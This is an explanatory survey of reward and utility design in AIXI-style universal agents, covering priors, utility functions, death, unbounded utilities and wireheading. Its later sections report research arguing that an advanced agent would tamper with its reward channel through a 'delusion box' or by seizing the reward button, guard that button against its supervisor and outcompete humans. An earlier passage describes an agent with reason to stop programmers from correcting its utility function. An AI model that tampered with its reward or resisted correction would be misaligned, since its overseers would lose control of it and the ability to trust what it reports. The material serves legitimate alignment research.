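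The next kind of problem is to find the minimum of a function *f*. The agent proposes an input *y*, the environment returns *f*(*y*), and the reward is −*f*(*y*). Hutter's examples include the shortest route through a set of towns, the cheapest way to build a car, a molecule that tastes as close as possible to strawberry, and a painting that some person A will like. A short program can compute the length of a route, and engineers can often model the cost of a car accurately enough, but only A can supply the value of a painting, one picture at a time. Hutter says somebody would have to scan A's brain to write that function down, which isn't possible with today's technology.

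The reward here lets an agent pursue a goal that nobody can write down, but someone still has to choose how the agent should use A's verdicts on the paintings. Hutter asks whether the agent should maximize the quality of its last proposal, the average quality of all its proposals, or the quality of its best one, and notes that the differences matter. He mostly uses the sum, which is equivalent to the average. An agent that maximizes the sum tries to please A with every painting it shows. That is the wrong goal if A wants one painting for the living room and doesn't mind looking at bad ones first, even though every reward is accurate.

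The same kind of problem shows why an agent must sometimes give up reward to find out more about it. In Hutter's example, the agent looks for the input with the lower value. There are two inputs, each with a value of 1, 2, 3 or 4, and all combinations are equally likely. The agent tries the first input and gets 2. The expected value of the second is 2.5, so an agent that considers only the next step will always stay with the first. But if the agent tries the second input once, it can then use whichever is lower, with an expected value of 1.75. The trial raises the expected value by 0.5 on that step and lowers it by 0.25 on each later step, so it is worthwhile if more than three steps remain, including the trial.

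In supervised learning, a teacher shows the agent examples and then asks it to complete a new one. For example, a parent points at trees and says "tree", then points at another and asks the child what it is. In Hutter's encoding, the examples and questions are observations, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The teacher computes the reward by checking the answer against a relation she already knows, such as which objects are trees.

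Most of what the agent learns here doesn't come through the reward. If the relation takes 10,000 bits to describe, the examples can convey all of it, since the agent needs to find the pattern in them anyway to predict its observations. The rewards only have to teach it to answer questions according to the pattern, which takes a short program of roughly the same length for any relation. Without examples, the rewards would have to convey all 10,000 bits. At one bit per answer at most, that would take at least 10,000 answers, and usually many more, because early on nearly all of them are wrong. (Hutter gives this as a plausibility argument and doesn't prove it.)

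Even if an agent learns about a principal's goals mostly from observation, the small amount of reward it receives still determines what it does with that knowledge. If the teacher reliably gave a reward of 1 for wrong answers, AIXI would use the same examples to work out which answers were wrong, and give those.

### Measuring intelligence across all goals

If AIXI can pursue any goal that somebody encodes as a reward, one can judge an agent by how well it does across all of them. Hutter's 2003 paper already ranked policies in this way. One policy is at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward under the universal mixture is at least as high after every history. Shane Legg and Hutter turned the idea into a single score in 2007. In the notation used so far, the score of a policy π is

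$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\nu},$$

where the sum runs over all computable environments, *V* is the policy's expected total reward in each, and simpler environments weigh more. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, since it maximises the same average.

An environment in this sum includes its reward function, so the same room with a different reward function counts as a separate environment. In one version of the room the agent is rewarded for tidying, and in another, equally simple version it is rewarded for making a mess. A robot that always tidies gets the maximum reward in the first and nothing in the second, so it averages half the maximum, as does a robot that always makes a mess. A robot that tries both and continues with whatever brings reward gets close to the maximum in both. The measure therefore favours agents that can take up any goal they receive,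 and a robot firmly committed to tidiness scores lower because of that commitment.

*From AGI to ASI* considers the objection that the set of all computable tasks is too broad to measure intelligence in a way that allows comparison with humans. One could limit the set to tasks "of current and future human interest", but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. The alternative is to give such tasks more weight without excluding the others. Either way, the measure would depend on a judgement about which goals matter, rather than on simplicity alone.

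The score also requires a limit on rewards, so Hutter assumes that every reward lies between zero and some fixed maximum, which guarantees that expected rewards exist. Without a limit, there could be, for every *n*, an environment with an *n*-bit description that gives a reward of 4ⁿ. Its weight is 2⁻ⁿ, so it would add 2ⁿ to the score. These contributions grow without end, so any two policies that collect them would have the same infinite score.

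A limit also keeps one task from dominating the rest. Multiplying all the rewards in an environment by a million leaves the best policy there unchanged, but it would make that environment count a million times as much in the sum. Like the utilities of different people, rewards in different environments don't come with a common scale. The limit imposes a rough one, but an environment whose rewards never total more than 0.01 still counts for little.

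Limiting each reward isn't enough for an agent that lives for ever. Hutter gives the example of an agent that can take 100 days of holiday after 10 days of work, 10,000 days after 100 days of work, and so on. It gets a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and 0 for each day of work. If it will live for 110 days, it should work for 10 and then rest for 100. If it will live for ever, it can always earn a longer holiday by working a little more, so it never stops working and its total reward is zero. Legg and Hutter avoid this by requiring that no environment give a total reward of more than 1 over the agent's life. Days of holiday in the distant future must then be worth less and less, and at some point the agent gains nothing by waiting longer.

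### Bad universal priors

In 2003 Hutter considered the choice of universal computer an unimportant detail of AIXI. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice can make AIXI follow almost any policy, however poor, and never learn that the policy is a mistake.

The construction works for any computable policy that earns some reward, such as a robot never leaving its dock. It modifies an ordinary universal computer so that a program runs as before only if it begins with seven zeros. Any string that begins differently starts a special environment. While the robot stays in the dock, this environment produces percepts with the same probabilities as the ordinary mixture. Once the robot leaves, the environment gives no reward from then on. The new computer is still universal because it can run every program the old one could, with seven zeros added to the front. But a random string begins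 with seven zeros with probability 1/128, so the special environment gets 127/128 of the prior weight.

Values lie between 0 and 1, and only the ordinary hypotheses give any chance of reward outside the dock, so leaving is worth at most 1/128, or about 0.008. If the supervisor sometimes presses the button while the robot is in the dock, and the robot expects a value of 0.01 from staying, it stays. While it stays, the special environment and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same percepts, so no evidence changes their weights, and the robot never learns whether the supervisor would press the button every evening for a tidy room.

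Whether AIXI can learn what brings reward therefore depends on whether its prior makes exploring worthwhile. A supervisor who always rewards the right results can still fail to teach the robot anything if it never produces them. She could stop pressing the button while the robot is in its dock, and the robot would go out once the expected value of staying fell below that of leaving. But to know this was necessary, she would have to understand the robot's prior as well as her own wishes.

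Leike and Hutter's result also affects the intelligence score, which uses a universal computer to weight environments. An AIXI built on one computer can score close to the minimum on a measure built on another. Hutter had also supported AIXI by a weaker standard, showing that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that, across all computable environments, this is true of every policy. Whenever another policy acts differently from a given one, some environment gives a high reward for the given policy's action and none for the other's. Because the class includes every possible reward function, even a robot that never leaves its dock is the best choice in some environment.

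### Rewards in recent universal agents

Several universal agents from 2025 and 2026 form their beliefs or choose their actions differently from AIXI, but still receive the reward as an input. In the basic setup of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a percept still consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike AIXI, the agent considers itself part of the world and predicts its own actions along with its percepts.

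This can change the agent's behaviour even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose two copies of the agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent's own choice is evidence of what its copy will choose, so it cooperates. It does this without any concern for the copy's reward, because mutual cooperation gives it more reward than mutual defection. The payoffs of the game come from outside the agent, just as the supervisor's button does.

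AIXI predicts observations and rewards and then plans. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment and instead directly predicts its own *return*, the discounted total of its rewards over a fixed number of steps. To make the possible returns easier to handle, it rounds them down to one of a few levels. For example, with a discount factor of 0.5 and three steps that bring rewards of 1, 0 and 1, the return is 0.5 × (1 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.625, which the agent records as 0.5 if the levels are multiples of 0.25. It can only calculate a return once all three rewards have arrived, so it adds past returns to its history at intervals and learns to predict the next one from them.

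At each step AIQI compares the predicted returns of its possible actions and usually takes the best, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random. A robot that does this will eventually leave its dock and find out what happens. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best value it could achieve, provided that its hypotheses include the correct predictor of its own returns. They cite an earlier proof by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee that it will eventually get closer to that best value than a quarter of the full range of values. The guarantee compares the agent only with the best it can still do from its current position, so a robot that breaks by falling down the stairs during a random move only has to do as well as a broken robot can.

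Reward is even more central to AIQI than to AIXI. AIXI must predict camera images, so its hypotheses have to account for the room and may include a detailed model of the supervisor. AIQI's hypotheses only have to predict how much reward will follow an action, so they need to represent the supervisor only as far as that prediction requires. Wyeth and Hutter's agent needs a utility function from its designer instead of a reward signal.

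## Can a universal agent be given a utility function instead of a reward?

AIXI's equation still works if a designer replaces the sum of rewards in its square brackets with a utility function *u* over whole histories. The agent's percepts then consist only of observations, and its next action is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}u(a_1o_1\ldots a_mo_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1\ldots o_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

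The beliefs on the right and the planning on the left are the same as before. To recover AIXI, one puts the rewards back into the percepts and defines *u* as their sum. (This sum includes past rewards, but they add the same amount to every possible future, so they don't affect which action is best.)

With other utility functions, the past can change what the agent does. For example, a robot could have the utility function of the supervisor who assigns the maximum utility to seven tidy evenings in a row and zero to anything less. If the room is untidy on Wednesday, no later evening can make up for it, so the robot has no reason to tidy on Thursday. AIXI with a reward for each tidy evening would keep tidying.

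### Agents that compute their own utility

Several researchers replaced the reward with a utility function between 2005 and 2012. In *Optimal agents* (2005), Nick Hay used utility functions to represent what people want and treated AIXI as one application of a general theory of agents with the highest expected utility. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau objected that AIXI isn't fully autonomous because it relies on a teacher for its rewards.

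Orseau's work uses a general agent with an interchangeable utility function. Bill Hibbard describes an agent of the same form in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The agent consists of a prior over environments, a utility function, a discount function, a set of actions and a set of observations. After every step, the utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the history so far, and the agent chooses actions to maximise the discounted sum of future numbers. AIXI is the special case in which the function returns the latest reward. Since a history includes the agent's actions as well as its observations, the function can give a low score to particular actions, such as driving into the supervisor's button.

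*AIXIjs* (2017) describes such agents as fully autonomous, since they receive their utility function "at birth" and need no supervision afterwards. But somebody still has to choose the function, and Orseau chose one that favours gaining knowledge.

Daniel Dewey's 2011 version, the *observation-utility maximiser*, assigns a single utility to the whole history, as in the equation above. Dewey was mainly interested in how it differs from an agent that maximises a reward signal. Suppose someone offers the tidy-room robot a software update that would make it assign the maximum utility to every history. The robot evaluates the offer with its current utility function, which gives a low score to images of an untidy room. It refuses because it would stop tidying after the update. A robot that maximises a reward signal would accept the equivalent offer, to have its reward button taped down, because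 that would keep its future reward high.

Dewey also showed that any agent can be described as an observation-utility maximiser. The utility function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent acts as it actually would, and 0 to every other history. Even a robot that never leaves its dock maximises a utility of this kind, so describing an agent this way places no limits on how it behaves or what it is good for. To design an agent using such a function, the designer must already know the right behaviour, as with a reward for following a fixed policy.

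### A utility function must be ready in advance

In 2012 Anja Heinisch proposed replacing AIXI's reward with a utility function over complete histories, to remove the agent's incentive to threaten or deceive whoever presses the reward button. She pointed out that the change loses no generality, since any sum of rewards is itself a utility function over histories.

Giving the agent a utility function instead of a reward makes the designer's task harder. A supervisor with a reward button can wait until she sees the room before deciding how much reward to give, but a utility function must be complete before the robot's first step and must score every history the robot might consider, including those nobody has imagined. Heinisch concluded that specifying a utility function is strictly harder than setting up rewards, but also strictly safer.

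The safety claim holds for attacks on the person with the button, because the robot gains nothing by controlling her. Alex Mennen replied the same year, in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, that the new function still depends only on what the agent can observe, so the agent could tamper with its inputs instead. Hibbard's proposal to define utilities over the agent's model of the world is one attempt to deal with this.

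Heinisch also considered what happens if the utility function changes during the agent's life, perhaps because programmers correct a mistake. Suppose a robot chooses between two jobs, A and B, on each of two evenings. Its utility function assigns 10 to doing A twice, −1 to A then B, 0 to B then A, and 1 to doing B twice. Before the second evening, the programmers will install a new function that swaps the first two values, so that doing A twice gets −1 and A then B gets 10.

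A robot that ignores the coming change starts with A, expecting to do A again for a utility of 10. On the second evening it has the new function and does B, which is the worst result by its original function. A robot that judges by its current function but foresees the change starts with B, because it knows it will do B on the second evening, and gets a utility of 1. This robot has a reason to stop the programmers, because it could get 10 if its function stayed the same. A robot that judges everything by the last function it will have starts with A and welcomes the change. Heinisch noted that such an agent would accept any change that made its function easier to satisfy, including one that gave every history the maximum utility.

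### When is there a best policy?

In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter suggested that AIXI might seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it, and that a utility function users can specify separately may therefore be desirable. Orseau's general agent already allowed many utility functions, but he hadn't rigorously worked out which of them make sense. The agent is supposed to follow the policy with the highest expected utility, but for some functions no such policy exists.

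In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent can wait or act at each step. If it first acts at step *t*, it receives a reward of 1 − 1/*t*. All other rewards are zero, and there is no discounting. The agent gets 0.9 if it first acts at step 10, 0.99 at step 100 and 0.999 at step 1,000. It would always get more by acting one step later, but if it waits forever, it gets nothing. Hutter's worker, who could always earn a longer holiday by working a little more, faces a similar problem.

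Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be *continuous*, which means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. More precisely, for any infinite history, the highest and lowest utilities among all histories that share its first *n* steps must both approach its own utility as *n* grows.

The example fails this test for the history in which the agent waits forever. That history has a utility of 0, but after waiting any number of steps, the agent could still act later and get a utility of almost 1.

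Discounted rewards pass the test because the rewards after step *n* together count for less and less as *n* grows. If the reward at step *t* in the example is multiplied by 0.9 to the power *t*, acting is worth 0.486 at step 3, 0.492 at step 4, and 0.472 at step 5, so the agent should act at step 4.

The proof that continuity guarantees a best policy relies on the agent having only finitely many actions and percepts. There is a sequence of policies whose values approach the highest possible value. Infinitely many of them must share the same first action. Infinitely many of those must also share the same second action after each possible percept, and so on. The shared choices make up a single policy. Since the distant future makes little difference to a continuous utility, this policy achieves the highest possible value.

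Continuity rules out some goals people might well have. A designer may want the robot never to break a vase, and so assign 1 to histories without a broken vase and 0 to all others. This function isn't continuous, because however long the vases have survived, the robot could break one on the next step. A best policy may still exist, such as staying in the dock, so continuity is sufficient but not necessary for a best policy to exist. The designer could make the function continuous by subtracting 0.9 to the power *t* for a vase broken at step *t*, but then the penalty would be smaller for vases broken later.

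### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Every hypothesis in the universal mixture is a program, and some programs stop producing percepts. For example, a program might output a camera image for each of the first thousand steps and then compute forever without producing another. The mixture has to include such programs because no algorithm can identify all of them. Doing so would require solving the halting problem, which means determining for every program whether it eventually finishes.

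A hypothesis of this kind may predict only a finite history. At the point where it can stop, its probabilities for the next percept sum to less than one. For example, it might give a probability of 0.6 to an image of a tidy room and 0.3 to an image of an untidy one, leaving 0.1 unassigned. A function that assigns probabilities this way is a *semimeasure*, and the missing 0.1 is its *semimeasure loss*.

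AIXI's designer doesn't have to decide what the missing probability means. The usual formula for a policy's value multiplies each reward by the probability of receiving it, so the missing probability adds nothing. But if a utility function scores complete histories, the designer needs either a score for histories that end early or another rule for handling the missing probability.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the loss as the probability that the agent dies. The agent's policy only gives an action in response to a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent can't act again. They prove that for an agent that maximises expected reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where every reward is zero. The agent therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, although no one specified that value.

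Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows how this affects a choice. The agent has two actions, 1 and 2, and the reward equals the number of the action. Action 1 is safe, while action 2 ends the interaction half the time, before the reward arrives. Rewards at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An agent that always chooses action 1 gets

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\cdots=1.$$

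If it always chooses action 2, each reward is twice as large, but the agent receives the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. The value of this policy is

$$2\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18+\cdots\right)=\tfrac23.$$

Without the danger, always choosing action 2 would be worth 2. With it, the safe policy is better.

Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, but the hidden zero means that it can. Suppose the tidy-room robot knows its environment and can get a value of 0.3 by continuing to work, or break itself permanently by driving down the stairs. With rewards between 0 and 1, it keeps working. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the value of working becomes −0.7, but the value of breaking itself is still 0 because a broken robot receives no more percepts, so it drives down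 the stairs. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes an action that leads to certain death whenever it has one. The designer can prevent this reversal by modelling death as an explicit state and subtracting 1 from its reward too.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this effect as a safety mechanism. An agent with negative rewards would want to shut itself down, and might do so once it was capable enough, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. Unlike other proposals of this kind, this one doesn't require designers to specify a condition that triggers shutdown, which a clever agent might find a way around. But Martin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that wants to destroy itself is dangerous too,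 and that giving it a reasonably safe way to do so would be a significant design problem.

AIXI, unlike the agent in these theorems, has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and its estimates are biased downwards. Suppose the true environment ends the robot's operation with probability 0.1 at every step. The robot compares this hypothesis with a second one, under which it never dies and the probabilities of all other outcomes are rescaled to add up to one. Each step the robot survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9, so after 20 steps, even odds fall to about 0.12 to 1. Only the robot's death would count in favour of the dangerous hypothesis, and the robot can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that, for the actions AIXI takes, its estimate of its probability of dying tends to zero whatever the true risk is.

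AIXI doesn't necessarily conclude that it is immortal. If one action is perfectly safe and another is a jump off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence against its belief that jumping is fatal. It becomes less cautious only about risks it has taken and survived. A designer who relies on a positive reward range to make AIXI cautious should therefore expect that caution to fade.

### Treating the missing probability as ignorance

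Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a program usually stops predicting when the agent is about to die. The program may be a poor model that stops predicting while the robot and the room continue as before. On this reading, the missing 0.1 represents ignorance about what comes next.

The agent then has a whole set of probability distributions, namely all those that give every event at least the probability that the semimeasure gives it. In the example, the probability of a tidy room lies somewhere between 0.6 and 0.7, and that of an untidy room between 0.3 and 0.4. To make a decision, the agent needs a rule for choosing within this set. Wyeth and Hutter examine the *Choquet integral*, which for utilities that are never negative is

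$$\int_0^{\infty}\nu(u\ge b)\,db.$$

The Choquet integral takes the probability ν that the utility is at least *b*, and adds up these probabilities over all levels *b*. Suppose a tidy room has a utility of 1 and an untidy one has a utility of 0.2, and ν gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, leaving 0.1 unassigned. The utility is certain to be at least 0.2, which contributes 0.2. It reaches the levels between 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.6, which contributes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The total of 0.68 is the ordinary expected utility if the unassigned 0.1 goes to the untidy room. For bounded utilities, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility in the set, so an agent that maximises it prepares for the worst case.

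If the missing 0.1 meant death with a utility of 0, the expected utility would be 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.66. Solomonoff instead rescales the available predictions so that they add up to one, which gives 0.66 / 0.9, or about 0.73. The worst-case rule also handles shifts in the utility scale better. Subtracting 1 from both utilities lowers its result by exactly 1, from 0.68 to −0.32. If death keeps a utility of 0, the same shift lowers the result under the death reading by only 0.9, from 0.66 to −0.24.

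When rewards are non-negative and discounted, and 0 is a possible reward, assuming the worst case gives the same value as assuming death, because the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. In the perilous environment, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation after a prediction fails is a reward of 1 at every later step. This raises the value of always choosing action 2 from 2/3 to 4/3, making it better than the safe policy. If the designer added 0 to the possible rewards, the value would fall back to 2/3 and the safe policy would be better again, even though the environment never gives a reward of 0.

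The main technical advantage of the Choquet integral is computational. Nobody can compute AIXI's values exactly, but some quantities are *lower semicomputable*, which means a program can produce a series of estimates that never decrease and that approach the true value. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value of a policy is lower semicomputable if the utility function is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable, and the predictions are lower semicomputable too. The value of the best policy is then also lower semicomputable, because a program can work through all the policies and keep track of the highest estimate so far.

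The estimates rise because running the hypotheses for longer reveals more of their predictions, and each new prediction replaces a worst-case assumption with a value at least as good. Under the death reading with negative rewards, a new prediction can instead replace a zero with a negative number, so the estimate may fall.

This advantage is modest because existing approximations to AIXI need only estimates that eventually settle down, even if they rise and fall along the way. The stronger property can help prove that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time and program length, converges. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance alone gives no reason for pessimism, and they suggest looking for a better-justified way to redistribute the missing probability.

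### Utilities without an upper limit

If the agent has a finite lifetime and finitely many possible percepts, it can have only finitely many histories, so one of them has the highest utility and every expected utility is finite. Wyeth and Hutter allow infinite histories, but a continuous utility function is still bounded if there are finitely many actions and percepts. Without such restrictions, expected utility may not exist.

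Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proved an early version of this for environments that turn one whole number into another. If the prior gives positive probability to every computable environment that fits the data, and has a computable lower bound, then a computable utility function has well-defined expectations only if it is bounded. His *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extended the argument to agents that interact with their environment over infinitely many steps.

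The later proof makes three assumptions:

- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and a program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's description.
- The utility depends only on the infinite sequence of percepts.
- A program can look at the beginning of a sequence and sometimes guarantee that the utility will be at least a certain number, whatever comes next. There is no upper limit to the numbers it can guarantee.

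The robot's percepts could include a counter that can show any whole number, and the robot's utility could be the next number on the counter. For any program that prints a number and halts, some environment reproduces everything the robot has observed so far and then shows that number, whatever the robot does. This environment fits all the evidence, so its probability never falls below its prior.

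Given a list of all programs, let *B*(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs prints before halting. *B* exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If some computable function were an upper bound on *B* for all large enough *n*, one could write a program that computes its own position in the list, calculates the bound there and prints a larger number. This would contradict the bound, because *B* at that position is at least as large as anything the program prints.

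The environments that show these numbers also become less probable down the list, but their probabilities have a computable lower bound. *B* therefore grows fast enough to outweigh them infinitely often. Each time it does, the environment's utility multiplied by its probability is at least 1. The robot's expected utility contains infinitely many such terms, so the sum is either infinite or undefined. The robot's actions don't affect these environments, so the same is true for every policy, and the robot can't use expected utility to compare policies. De Blanc proves that the expected utility is always undefined if the utility also has no lower limit and a program can guarantee arbitrarily low values.

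Even a slowly growing utility leads to this problem if it has no limit like the one Hutter places on rewards. If the robot's utility is the logarithm of the number on the counter, it still has no upper limit, and the logarithm of *B* also exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Changing the prior doesn't help if the new one also gives every computable environment a positive weight with a computable lower bound.

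De Blanc considers four replies, each of which gives up one part of the set-up. The first drops the assumption that utility depends only on percepts. He regards this assumption as perhaps the most questionable in the paper, comparing an agent that fits it to a person who cares about perceptions of their family and not about the family itself. Without it, his theorem wouldn't apply, but he thinks a similar argument might.

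The second reply is to use a utility function that no program can compute. De Blanc's example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence, which is unbounded but, he says, has a finite expected value. With one of the priors he describes, the *i*-th program in a list gets a weight of about 2 to the minus *i*, while the complexity of its output under a fixed policy grows only roughly with the logarithm of *i*. However, an agent with this utility function would seek out complex percepts, which few people would want a household robot to do.

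The third is to consider fewer environments. This makes the agent less universal, and somebody has to decide which computable environments to leave out.

De Blanc suggests that the simplest reply may be a bounded utility function, which guarantees that every expected utility exists. Savage's axioms require one anyway. But a bound also affects which gambles the agent accepts. Suppose the designer assigns *n* tidy evenings a utility of 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which never exceeds 1. Forty-four tidy evenings already have a utility of about 0.99. A robot certain of getting them would turn down a gamble with a 98 per cent chance of a thousand tidy evenings and a 2 per cent chance of none, because the gamble's expected utility is only about 0.98.

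## Does the agent pursue the state of the world or its own inputs?

An agent that maximises a reward signal, or any other function of its percepts, can do well either by changing the world or by changing what it perceives. *Wireheading* means raising the reward signal, or producing favourable evidence, without bringing about what the designer meant the signal or evidence to indicate. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard traces the name to experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats stopped eating to activate a wire to their brains' pleasure centres. The tidy-room robot wireheads when it presses its own button or holds a photograph in front of its lens.

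### The delusion box

According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so wouldn't do what its users were trying to train it to do. In 2011, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* formalized this worry by adding one device to the agent's world.

Ring and Orseau's *delusion box* sits between the environment and the agent. Each action has two parts, a command to the environment and a program for the box. The environment produces a percept, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the box passes percepts through unchanged. The agent doesn't initially know that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored long enough to consider the box as probable as their arguments require.

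They compare four agents that plan in the same way and differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future:

- The *reinforcement-learning agent* has a utility at each step equal to its latest reward, which lies between 0 and 1.
- The *goal-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 once, at the step when its observations satisfy some goal, and each step of delay halves what this is worth.
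- The *prediction-seeking agent* gets 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
- The *knowledge-seeking agent* prefers percepts that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible.

The reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let *p* be its probability that the box exists, and let *r̄* be the average reward it would otherwise get in a world with a box. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *p r̄* + (1 − *p*), even if every world without a box pays the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

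$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest tidying earns the robot 0.5 on average, it will use the box once it is more than 67 per cent sure that the box exists. If tidying earns 0.9, the threshold is 91 per cent. A supervisor can raise the threshold by rewarding tidying more generously, but exploration can bring the robot arbitrarily close to certainty that the box exists, so it will keep tidying only if tidying always earns the maximum.

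The goal-seeking agent chooses the box at a much lower probability. Suppose its goal is to see two images of a clear floor in a row, and clearing the floor takes ten steps. The box can produce the two images in two steps. Since each step of delay halves the value, the box is the better choice once its probability exceeds 2^(2 − 10), or about 0.4 per cent.

A prediction-seeking agent would have the box show the same image for ever, because a real room with a toddler in it keeps producing surprises. The knowledge-seeking agent seeks those surprises and has no lasting use for the box, since the output of a program it wrote itself teaches it nothing about the room. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They call their results "statements" with "arguments" because most of them fall short of full proofs.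 Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that the knowledge-seeking agent has a very specialised utility function. Building an agent that seeks surprises doesn't help someone who wants a different outcome, such as a tidy room.

The reinforcement-learning agent only needs the box to overwrite its reward, so it can still receive accurate camera images. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the images themselves, so they no longer observe the world accurately.

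This matters once the agent can come to harm. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box already has the maximum reward, so it can gain more only by keeping its program running. Ring and Orseau consider a simplified case where the only other program it could turn into always sets the reward to 0. In that case, the best policy for collecting reward is also the best policy for an agent that wants only to preserve its own code. The goal-seeking agent faces a conflict because it needs to see the world to stay safe, but the box hides the world from it. It might therefore find a safe place before using the box, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

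### Would an advanced agent take control of its reward?

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has found the delusion box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for something like it. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards fit both the *distal* hypothesis, that reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis, that it equals the number the camera reads, because the two numbers have always matched. The agent could test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

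The argument applies to agents that plan over a long period in an environment they have to learn about. It has six assumptions, which in plain words are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses about its environment, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It isn't strongly biased in advance towards the distal hypothesis.
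4. It can test which hypothesis is right, and the test is cheap on either hypothesis.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why the agent couldn't do something, then an agent with enough possible actions probably can. This includes taking control of its reward.
6. An advanced agent can beat weaker ones at a game if winning is possible. The relevant game is the one against people who try to stop it.

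The first four assumptions lead the agent to run the test, and the other two let it act on the result.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tidy-room robot gives probability 0.8 to "reward follows tidiness" and 0.2 to "reward follows the button". If reward follows the button, tidying still yields an average reward of 0.9, because the supervisor usually remembers to press the button.

| Action | Reward follows tidiness (0.8) | Reward follows the button (0.2) | Expected reward |
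|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 1 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Press the button | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

Pressing the button once as a test lowers the robot's expected reward for that step by 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78. Afterwards the robot knows which hypothesis is right and can get a reward of 1 at every step, compared with an expected 0.98 from tidying without the test. The test therefore gains 0.02 for each later step, so the robot runs it if more than 39 steps remain, even though it considers the tidiness hypothesis four times as probable as the other.

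The result depends on several of the assumptions. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.02 for the button hypothesis, the test takes 489 later steps to become worthwhile instead of 39. If the robot can brush against the button on its way past, losing an expected 0.01 in reward, a single later step is enough. If the supervisor never forgets, tidying yields a reward of 1 under both hypotheses, so the test gains nothing. An agent can gain from controlling its reward only if doing the intended task yields less than the maximum reward, is less reliable or takes more effort.

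The illustration also assumes that the robot learns nothing from ordinary work. In practice, one unrewarded step of tidying would refute the tidiness hypothesis. Waiting for such a step loses one reward if the button hypothesis is true, an expected loss of 0.2. Running the test loses one reward if the tidiness hypothesis is true, an expected loss of 0.8. Waiting is therefore better, so the robot never experiments, but it still switches to the button the first time the supervisor forgets.

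Once the robot knows that its reward depends on the button, it also has a reason to protect the button. It can always make a reward of 1 at every future step slightly more probable by adding another safeguard, such as a lock, a spare battery or a barrier between the supervisor and the switch. Cohen and Hutter, writing for The Decoder, conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the danger is that the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food.

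### Which assumptions are most open to doubt?

Cohen has since published deliberately optimistic estimates of how often each assumption would fail. The highest were for the assumptions that the agent learns rationally, that it has no strong bias, and that the test would require little sacrifice.

A robot that acts much like a human cleaner doesn't freely weigh the value of information, and it may never try the button, because human cleaners don't. Cohen doubts that developers will accept this limit once agents can far outperform the people they imitate.

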